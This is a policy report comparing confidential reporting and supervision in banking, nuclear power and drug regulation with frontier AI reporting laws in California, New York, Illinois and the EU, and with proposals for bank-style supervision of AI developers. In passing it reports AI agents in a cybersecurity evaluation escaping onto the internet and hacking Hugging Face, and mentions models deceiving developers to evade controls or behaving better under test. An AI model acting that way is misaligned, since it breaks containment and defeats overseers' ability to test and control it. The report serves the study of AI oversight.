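# The limits of banking, nuclear and drug reporting rules as models for frontier AI

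## How banks, nuclear plants and drug makers report in confidence, and what AI developers report today

In confidential regulatory reporting, a firm gives a government agency information about its operations that the public does not see. Banks, nuclear power plants and drug makers have had to do this for decades. Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to place similar duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Many people who want the duties to go further use one of the older industries as a model. Critics respond that bank, reactor and drug rules depend on conditions that AI lacks, such as an accepted measure of safety or a regulator whose permission the firm needs.

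US regulators differ in how much they publish about banks, nuclear plants and drug makers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts most reactor event notices on its website, often by the next working day, whereas bank regulators never publish the rating they give a bank. Disclosure about drug makers falls somewhere between the two. This section uses US practice for all three industries because American proposals for AI usually borrow from it.

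### Banks

Every insured US bank files a quarterly statement of its finances, the Call Report, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. Regulators publish nearly all of it. The largest banks also send the Federal Reserve data that it keeps confidential, and the very largest file a report on their cash and funding every business day.

These returns inform supervision, which is oversight by officials who may demand information from a firm at any time and have discretion over what to examine and how to respond. These officials, called examiners, review a bank's records, staff and controls. They examine a small, healthy bank every 12 or 18 months. Each of the largest banks has its own team of examiners all year, and an examiner may stay at the same bank for several years. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so they can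 request a document without suspecting wrongdoing.

When examiners find a weakness, they write it up as a "matter requiring attention". The bank's board has to correct it, usually by an agreed date, and the examiners come back to check. They also give the bank a CAMELS rating, which grades capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5. Some of the grading is arithmetic, such as calculating the capital ratio, but some is judgement, especially for management. A poor grade can hinder a merger, but the bank is not allowed to tell its shareholders its grade.

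Bank examination findings and ratings are confidential supervisory information, which is information a bank regulator creates or obtains through supervision. The law restricts its disclosure by both the regulator and the bank. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, this information belongs to the Federal Reserve Board even when the bank holds a copy. The bank can share it with its directors and staff and, under certain conditions, with outside lawyers and auditors, but needs permission to share it with anyone else. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, has an exemption for bank examination reports.

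Fear of bank runs accounts for much of this secrecy. Depositors who learn that examiners have downgraded a bank have good reason to withdraw their money before others do, and enough withdrawals will cause a weak bank to fail when it might otherwise have survived. Regulators also rely on managers to volunteer problems, which managers do more readily when the examiner cannot repeat what they say. This second reason is harder to test, and the secrecy also shields regulators' own misjudgements. Regulators must still publish their final enforcement orders, and the Federal Reserve publishes large banks' stress-test results.

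Banks must also file event reports, which are due within a fixed time after a specified event. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has happened. It generally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction to the Treasury, and the law forbids it to tip off the customer.

### Nuclear plants

The NRC licenses each US reactor to operate for up to 40 years and can renew the licence. The licence includes technical specifications, which limit pressures and temperatures and set out which pumps and generators must be in working order. If a plant falls outside these specifications, its operator must apply a prescribed remedy within a set time or shut the reactor down.

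The NRC also stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where they have on-site offices and the same immediate access as plant employees. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) contrast nuclear oversight, where these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time, with AI, where officials cannot find out for themselves which systems a developer runs internally.

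Operators phone event notices to a 24-hour NRC operations centre. They have one hour to report a declared emergency or a deliberate departure from licence conditions made to protect the public. They have four hours to report a shutdown that the technical specifications require, an emergency trip of a running reactor, or any safety matter on which the company plans a press release. They have eight hours for less urgent matters, such as serious damage to a safety barrier or the transfer of a contaminated person to hospital. The deadlines can be this short because the first call need not explain the event. For most of these events, operators send a written account of causes and corrections within 60 days.

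The NRC publishes most of the notices and written reports that the law requires. It also publishes inspection findings, colour-coded from green to red partly according to changes in core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of a damaged core. It withholds security arrangements and proprietary designs. In this industry, secrecy meant to encourage candour mainly covers information that operators volunteer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, evaluates plants in private. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC keep secret some safety reports that the institute had volunteered, out of concern that such reports would otherwise stop coming.

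### Drug makers

Before a company tests a new drug in people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan and laboratory evidence and waits 30 days for any objection. During the trial, it must report every suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and a few similar outcomes. "Unexpected" means the reaction is not in the safety information the company has already given to the doctors running the trial. The company must report within 15 days of deciding that a case qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, it must report within 7 days of first receiving the information, so that it cannot extend the deadline by taking longer to decide.

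After a drug is approved, its maker must still report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. It puts the rest into periodic reports, quarterly for three years and yearly after that. Doctors and patients also report reactions, which gives the FDA a source that the company does not control.

Trade secrets are the main ground for confidentiality in drug regulation. The FDA will not normally confirm that a trial application exists unless the company has already made it public. It protects formulas and manufacturing methods before and after approval, and it removes patients' names. Once it approves a drug, though, it releases its scientific reviews, and it keeps a public database of reported adverse reactions. In 2025 it began publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug, which it had long kept secret. Its inspectors visit factories and trial sites, but it does not station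 anyone permanently at one firm.

### Eight features to test

Eight features do most of the work in these regimes, though not every regime has all of them.

1. A standing duty to report. The firm files on a schedule without waiting for a question, as banks do each quarter and drug sponsors each year.
2. A right to demand more. Officials can ask for documents, data or explanations beyond the regular filing. Bank examiners do it daily, and the NRC can require an operator to answer in writing under oath.
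3. Legal confidentiality. A statute or rule shields what the firm hands over. The shield is widest for banks and narrowest for reactors.
4. Staff dedicated to one firm. Large banks and nuclear plants have them, drug makers do not.
5. Timed event reports. The law names the occurrence and starts a clock, from one hour for a reactor emergency to 15 days for a drug reaction.
6. Agreed measures. Regulator and firm use the same quantities or definitions, so that two reports can be compared.
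7. A sanction behind the request. A firm that withholds information has something to lose. In all three industries this includes licensing leverage, the power a regulator gains because the firm needs its permission to operate or sell.
8. Penalties for false statements. Lying to a federal agency on a material matter is a crime in itself, whatever the subject, and each industry has further rules of its own.

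### What the American states require of AI developers

In the United States, the reporting duties on frontier developers come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three states that have enacted such laws, California, New York and Illinois. The three acts share most of their vocabulary. Each applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or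 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report confidentially on internal deployment, which means using AI models inside the company, including models never released to the public. Internal use can start well before the public hears of a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment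 of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses itself. Kwon and Casper point out that it need not send the underlying evaluation data.

SB 53 also requires a developer to notify the same office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke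 it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside SB 53. Most of the act's definitions are too narrow to cover an intrusion that injures nobody and destroys less than a billion dollars of property.

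Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. These secrecy rules are weaker than those for banks, because nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from publishing its own filings. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents starting on 1 January 2027, so there is no official public count yet of what developers have reported.

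On paper, New York's law is the closest to bank supervision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and an amending act then replaced its text with one much closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so developers have no obligations under it yet. The amended act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, and requires large developers to pay the office's costs. The quarterly internal-use summary is the same as California's, except that the office must agree to any other schedule. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or knowing enough to believe so, a much shorter deadline than California's.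 The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states.

A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the information changes materially. That makes it a material-change report, one that falls due when something important changes, regardless of the regular schedule, but as the act stands, a sudden jump in what a model can do does not trigger it. The office could become something like a supervisor through its rule-making power, which lets it add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, without going back to the legislature. Narayan proposes that the office also share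 the confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the state laws to require a yearly independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties, including the audits, begin in 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and must make disclosure statements every year. The auditor may read everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer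 may redact the auditor's report for trade secrets and security before giving it to the state. A private auditor may therefore know more than the regulator, the reverse of a bank examination.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can comply. Only companies that sign the Code commit to following it, and Meta, for one, declined to sign that summer. Delaney and colleagues note that a developer that hasn't signed must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

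Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The report must describe how the developer uses the model, including to build or check other models. It is uncertain whether these requirements apply to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper read the Act as probably covering a system that a firm puts into service for its own use, but they find that the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. A purely internal model would then appear mainly in the company's general safety framework.

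The Code requires reports on a broader range of events than the American state laws do. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must report the theft of a model's weights within five days even if nobody has been harmed, whereas California generally requires a report only if the theft has injured someone.

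Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act itself also lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

### Which features the AI laws have

| Feature | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois act (from 2027–28) | EU AI Act and Code |
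|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing duty to report | Yes: quarterly summaries | Yes: quarterly summaries | Yes: quarterly summaries, yearly audit | Yes: model reports |
| 2. Right to demand more | No | Partly: the office can add duties by rule | Partly: redacted audit report on request | Yes, under the Act |
| 3. Legal confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Staff dedicated to one firm | No | No | No | No |
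| 5. Timed event reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, for signatories |
| 6. Agreed measures | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Sanction behind the request | Civil penalty, up to $1 million | Civil penalty, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalty, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines under the Act |
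| 8. Penalties for false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the Act |

The sixth row needs explaining because the laws do contain numbers. These determine which companies and which disasters count, but not what a developer should measure short of a disaster. Delaney and colleagues observe that SB 53 and the RAISE Act make a developer follow its own plan for managing risk but set no minimum standard for the plan. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find the same gap in the reports, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal models a developer should disclose. They suggest disclosing items such as scores on a few public benchmarks, the share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models, and how long those models work without a person steering them. No law has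 adopted such a list, so two developers could file truthful quarterly summaries that an official cannot compare.

Researchers disagree over how much checking SB 53 allows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the act into practice, describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering government to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the act. The statute's text favours Kwon and Casper's reading. It requires officials to review incident reports, protects employees who disclose dangers, and lets the Attorney General sue, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect developers or compel them to answer follow-up questions. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for assessment and ensure that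 the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California may yet require more of AI developers than SB 53 now does. Recommendations that accompanied the governor's November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for baseline standards set by the state rather than the companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority to order a shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to act on these proposals before they imposed any new duties on developers.

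## The case for supervising AI developers as large banks are supervised

No AI law yet assigns a team of officials to a single developer, and California's law gives officials no right to request more information than the developer has filed. Advocates of bank-style supervision for AI would change both. They argue that officials cannot write good detailed rules for a technology they do not yet understand, so the law should first give them access to the companies and the power to act on what they learn.

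### Wills's three conditions

Peter Wills, who writes for the research organisation GovAI, does not consider supervision a good default because it gives officials real power, sometimes with little oversight. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he would allow it only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

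In a shorter essay, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that the alternatives to supervision are inadequate. Detailed rules written now would soon be out of date and might needlessly restrict useful work, since many of the worst risks are still speculative. Liability law would be poorly suited to harms to society at large, such as a model's help in developing weapons. Voluntary commitments let the company decide whether to release a risky model. Under supervision, a government could watch developers closely, hold off on strict rules, and tighten its control if evidence of danger appeared.

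The American state laws are a harder alternative for Wills to dismiss, because they let a company revise its own safety plan as the technology changes. These laws lack a minimum standard, but a regulator could set one and update it regularly without having a bank examiner's discretion. The regulator would still need to know what was happening inside the companies, so the case for giving officials access is stronger than the case for giving them wide discretion over how to respond.

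Wills would start with a law barring companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. This would give officials the leverage that comes with granting licences. Developers would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could also ask for further documents, interview staff and observe internal meetings. They would learn about new capabilities before the public did, and about how a developer was using its own models.

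At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger releases to give institutions critical to public safety time to prepare.

Wills concedes that supervision could go wrong in several ways. Supervisors might become too deferential to companies that can pay far higher salaries, use their powers arbitrarily, or obstruct useful products. Companies might not know what they had to do to comply. The supervisors' remit might grow until they neglected the gravest risks, and the secrets they held would attract hackers. Wills judges that none of these dangers defeats the case for supervision, but says that avoiding them depends on how a government designs the regime and whom it hires.

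Wills cites aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as evidence that supervision could succeed, since companies in those fields also know more than officials. These examples show that governments can run such regimes, but not how often they prevent disasters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it correct them in time.

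### Why banks and reactors have their own supervisors

Michael Bennett, in an essay on the online forum LessWrong, builds on Wills's work and argues for "dedicated continuous supervision" of AI developers, in which particular officials follow one company all year. They would read frequent routine reports, meet everyone from directors to technical specialists, ask unscheduled questions and occasionally examine one subject in depth. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank groups.

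Britain's bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Bennett expects AI supervisors to do the same, except when they examine a model's internal workings. He suggests they do that at the developer's premises, so that no copy of the model leaves.

He would have supervisors ask for the evidence that the developer's own safety team relies on. This might include the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, logs of its outputs with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests. As the Federal Reserve does, supervisors would first check whether the company had a sound process for managing risk. If something looked wrong, they would examine the underlying data, for instance by trying to reproduce a surprising test result.

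Bennett gives five conditions that explain why banking and nuclear power have this kind of supervision while most industries do not.

| Condition | Why it favours a dedicated team | Bennett's view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Companies can prepare for predictable reports without reducing the risk | The incentives look strong, but he is unsure what makes gaming worse in some industries |
| Complexity | Officials need long experience of one company to understand it | The companies are large, and researchers understand the technology poorly |
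| Speed | Safety can worsen between scheduled inspections | The most serious future risks are likely to arise during development, before release |
| Stakes | Only very costly accidents justify the expense | He assumes a scale similar to banking and nuclear power |
| Few firms | A regulator can afford a team for each | Three to six US companies work at the frontier, compared with 54 US nuclear plants |

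The small number of firms is the easiest condition to verify, though Bennett thinks it may not last if advanced models become cheaper to build. Having few firms also makes the company a practical unit to regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar position, which is that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, as financial regulation does where risky products change quickly.

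The argument from complexity applies less well to AI developers than to banks. A large bank is hard to understand because it has thousands of staff and many connected businesses, but an examiner can learn how they fit together over several years. An official who spent as long at an AI company would learn how it makes decisions and which warnings its managers ignore. That official might still be unable to predict what a new model will do, because the company's own researchers often cannot.

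Bennett himself warns that a regime does not necessarily exist for good reasons. Public fear of nuclear accidents, for example, may explain some of the scrutiny of reactors. The timing of past changes to supervision gives his warning some support. The NRC began placing resident inspectors at plants before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but extended the programme to every site afterwards. The Federal Reserve reorganised its supervision of the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

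Meat inspection is a further reason for doubt. Since 1906, US law has generally required a federal inspector to be present whenever a slaughterhouse that sells across state lines is operating. Bennett's last two conditions cannot explain the rule, because there are hundreds of these slaughterhouses and an accident at one would not threaten the country. Public disgust at the slaughterhouses described in Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* explains more of it. A meat inspector has a narrower job than a bank examiner, but the example shows that governments sometimes pay for constant inspection of industries that don't meet all five conditions. The conditions may still be good reasons to supervise AI developers, but they are weak evidence that governments chose supervision for those reasons, or that it works wherever the conditions hold.

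### Do unsettled measures favour supervisors?

Banks and nuclear regulators use widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated chance of core damage at a reactor. Bennett concedes that AI has no equivalent, but he thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervisors over fixed rules. A rule that limits risk needs a way to measure it. If researchers have not agreed on a measure, a legislature may choose the wrong one and be slow to change it. A supervisor can ask for different evidence if the first kind proves uninformative.

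This is a good argument against fixed numerical rules, but it does not show that supervisors would succeed. Bank examiners can compare their judgement of a bank's managers with its capital ratio and losses. If two AI supervisors disagreed about whether a model was safe, they would have fewer results to settle the question. A company could more easily dispute an unwelcome finding, and a court or legislature would find it harder to tell a careful decision from an arbitrary one. In Wills's terms, the lack of settled measures makes the alternatives to supervision look worse, but it also increases the risks of discretion and makes supervision less likely to succeed.

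Supervisors could do useful work without an agreed measure of safety. They could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it left out bad results, and whether managers heard their staff's objections. They could do all this without deciding how safe a model is, but they would have to decide that before blocking a release on safety grounds. The case for letting supervisors investigate is therefore stronger than the case for letting them stop a project.

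### The most developed American design

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The plan is a blueprint for a federal law, though not a draft bill. The law would cover a developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because this test is based on spending rather than revenue, as in the state laws, it would also cover a company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue. The duties would apply to internal deployment as well as public releases.

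Each developer would publish a safety plan covering five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; the use of AI systems to build and test new ones; large-scale manipulation; and models acting outside human control. The plan would have to explain how the developer tests for each risk, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the plans and update those standards on a fixed schedule.

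ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety research improved, provided that the public's margin of safety never shrank. To apply that condition, someone would have to be able to compare margins of safety across different models and tests. Without an agreed measure, the regulator could keep every old requirement out of caution, or drop one with no clear way to show that the public was still as safe.

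#### The standing team

ARI proposes that two groups of officials check each developer. One would test its models, and the other, a dedicated team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine its safety practices. Each could find failures the other might miss. Testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, and examiners could find that the developer had never run the test.

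The officials would have to judge both whether a company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first judgment but would always reserve the second for the government. Most checks would take place in scheduled reviews, though an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. Officials would rotate between assignments to help them stay independent, but they would lose some of the familiarity with one company that Bennett values.

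#### Confidential filings on AI research automation

ARI gives AI research automation its own reporting system because such automation could speed up progress in every other risk area and advance faster than the regulator's review cycle. Developers would have to file confidential quarterly reports and report any material shift in automation within four business days of discovering it. ARI takes this pattern from US securities law, under which public companies report their finances each quarter and disclose certain major events within four business days.

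Developers would mainly report figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use when working on their own. Developers' estimates, such as how many hours of human research the systems had replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report what share of the systems' work a person had reviewed. If AI systems wrote 10,000 changes to a developer's training software in one quarter and staff reviewed 200, the developer would report a review rate of 2 per cent, which an examiner could check against its records.

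A review rate alone would not show whether the reviews were good. ARI would also ask whether staff could stop a change before it took effect, whether they had enough time and information to judge it, and whether the procedures kept people in control of important decisions. The standing team would be most useful for these questions because they call for judgement.

ARI leaves out some important details. It refers to four categories of disclosure but names only one, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. It leaves the rules for measurement to the regulator and does not say how large a shift must be to count as material. Securities law is more specific, because it lists many of the events a company must disclose, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. The four-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the shift, so a company that measured its automation once a quarter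 would rarely discover one between measurements. The regulator could fix this by requiring developers to measure more often.

Secrecy is another large difference from securities law. Investors and journalists read a public company's filings and can notice when the figures look wrong. Under ARI's plan, only the government would see most of what developers filed, although the public would get summaries of the safety category and a yearly report combining data from all the companies. Secrecy would protect valuable research, but examiners would have to catch errors that outsiders might otherwise have noticed. ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records. It would protect those that corrected honest mistakes and would not penalise any company merely for truthful reporting.

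#### Emergency orders

If a danger arose that the existing standards did not cover, named senior officials could order a developer to stop training a model, stop using it internally or withdraw it from the public. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

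US bank regulators have a stronger version of this power. A temporary order against a bank also takes effect immediately, but the bank has to go to court to have it set aside. ARI would require the government to go to court instead. That requirement limits the arbitrary use of power that worries Wills, though it could leave officials with three days to turn an alarming test result into evidence that would satisfy a judge.

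Another part of the plan may give officials more power than the 72-hour limit suggests. ARI wants developers to halt work during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, but does not say who could start one. If an examiner could, a routine disagreement might stop a project for weeks without a court order.

ARI argues that officials already use discretion with fewer limits than its plan would impose, because the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. ARI's plan would tie the regulator's decisions to criteria in the law and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could still set stricter rules.

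### Financial regulators in the EU

EU financial regulators could start overseeing AI developers without a new AI law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and investment firms running when their technology fails. It lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. In November 2025, they designated 19 companies, as Howcroft (2025) reported in *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*.

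OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported this. One speaker, Marc Andries, whom the three authorities had chosen to run this oversight (European Banking Authority, *ESAs appoint Director to lead their DORA joint oversight*, 2024), indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the system. The authorities have not set a timetable or designated any of these companies.

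The European Supervisory Authorities designate technology suppliers as critical according to how much the financial sector depends on them. They start with financial firms' registers of technology contracts, as Malta's financial regulator explains in *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025). They then consider whether essential services rely on the supplier and whether customers could switch to another. An AI developer could therefore qualify if many banks used its models, including through other companies' software.

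Designation under DORA would bring AI developers closer to bank supervision than the state laws do. Each critical supplier is assigned a joint examination team, and the lead overseer can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but not one that rejects a recommendation. In that case, regulators can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the supplier, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA*. The effect on a developer would depend on how much business it does with European financial firms. Risk managers also doubt how far the EU can make foreign technology companies comply, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*.

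DORA's purpose limits what the overseers could ask. They would have good reason to examine whether a developer could keep its service running, protect banks' data and recover from an attack. The legal news service Out-Law reported that they have also begun asking some suppliers already on the list how they assess and reduce risks from frontier AI. The authorities' July 2026 statement on those risks placed no new legal duties on AI developers, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026). A model that a developer used only to build other models would be harder to bring within DORA, because no bank would depend on it.

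## The case that the borrowed rules depend on conditions AI lacks

Advocates of supervision borrow individual pieces of the older regimes. ARI, for instance, takes its standing team from banking and its four-day report from securities law. Critics object that the pieces work only in combination. A drug maker has reason to report a bad reaction promptly because the same agency will judge its next drug and a doctor may report the reaction anyway. A legislature that copied only the 15-day deadline would receive reports but have little reason to trust them.

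Drug regulation offers some evidence for this objection. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had committed to 85 further studies after approval and had completed 26 of them five years later. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe a similar failure in the federal database where sponsors must record the results of clinical trials. Almost 55 per cent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules. Late filers risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing any. In both cases the duty was clear, but ignoring it had few consequences. Weak enforcement may not be the whole explanation, since studies can also be harder to finish once patients can get the drug from their doctors.

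### What supports drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's system "approval regulation". A company must test a product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether sales can begin. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise gather, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods to get the results accepted. Even a profitable company needs to keep a good reputation with the agency after a drug is approved, because it has other drugs yet to launch and new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents.

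The system also depends on facts about the industry. Officials can identify the product, usually a particular molecule, and the companies developing it. They can measure the harms they most expect. They can tell when a company is running a trial, and a company would struggle to sell an unapproved drug in secret because insurers would not pay for it. The number of companies is manageable, and doctors and other health professionals enforce their own standards.

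Several of these conditions are partly results of regulation. Officials know when a drug trial is under way because the law requires the sponsor to register the drug before testing it in people. Regulated companies have compliance departments to keep records and answer the agency's questions, often because a regulator told them to set one up. If AI lacks a condition only because no law has yet required it, its absence is a poor argument against passing such a law. The objection is stronger where the missing condition is knowledge, because requiring a company to file a test result does not ensure that scientists know what it means.

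### Where frontier AI fits badly

The first difficulty is deciding what the product is. Developers and customers can both change what a model can do by retraining it slightly on new data or adding software that lets it use tools. It is unclear how large a change would have to be before the result counted as a new product that needed fresh approval. These changes also make evidence harder to accumulate. Researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who take the same molecule, but they may learn little about one version of a model from a test of the previous one.

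Drug approval also assumes that the danger begins when people take the drug. A drug that fails in trials and is shelved is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it or the developer uses it carelessly. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs, or even the operation of data centres, rather than wait for a release.

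Carpenter and Ezell give most weight to uncertainty about the harms themselves. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks to which people can assign probabilities from those to which they cannot. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that the problem with AI is deeper, and that nobody can even list all the harmful events. A drug reviewer knows to look for liver damage, and knows how to detect it and what it leads to. Someone testing an AI model has no equivalent list. In red-teaming, a common method, testers attack a model to find its faults, but they mostly look for faults they have already imagined. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

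Banking shows that this difference is one of degree. Regulators had agreed measures and decades of data when they ran financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI also has a short record of real incidents since 2024, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. These incidents can add to the list of harms to look for, but they are too few to show how often each kind will happen.

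Risks from AI may also spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a dangerously misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as the developer intended, to build or update other models. The fault could then reach systems that had passed their own tests. A model trained in a country with weak rules can also do damage elsewhere, and Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs. The potential for risks to spread is a good reason not to treat each model as a separate medicine, but a weaker reason not to copy bank supervision, since bank failures also spread and supervisors already look for connections between firms.

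### What drug regulation can still teach

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but they do not think these difficulties rule it out. They use the FDA's history to show how such conditions can develop.

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove dangerous ones, but gave them no veto over new drugs. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof that a drug worked became a requirement in 1962. By then, pharmacologists and statisticians had developed better ways to run trials. The FDA later began accepting early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Researchers still dispute how far to trust these substitutes.

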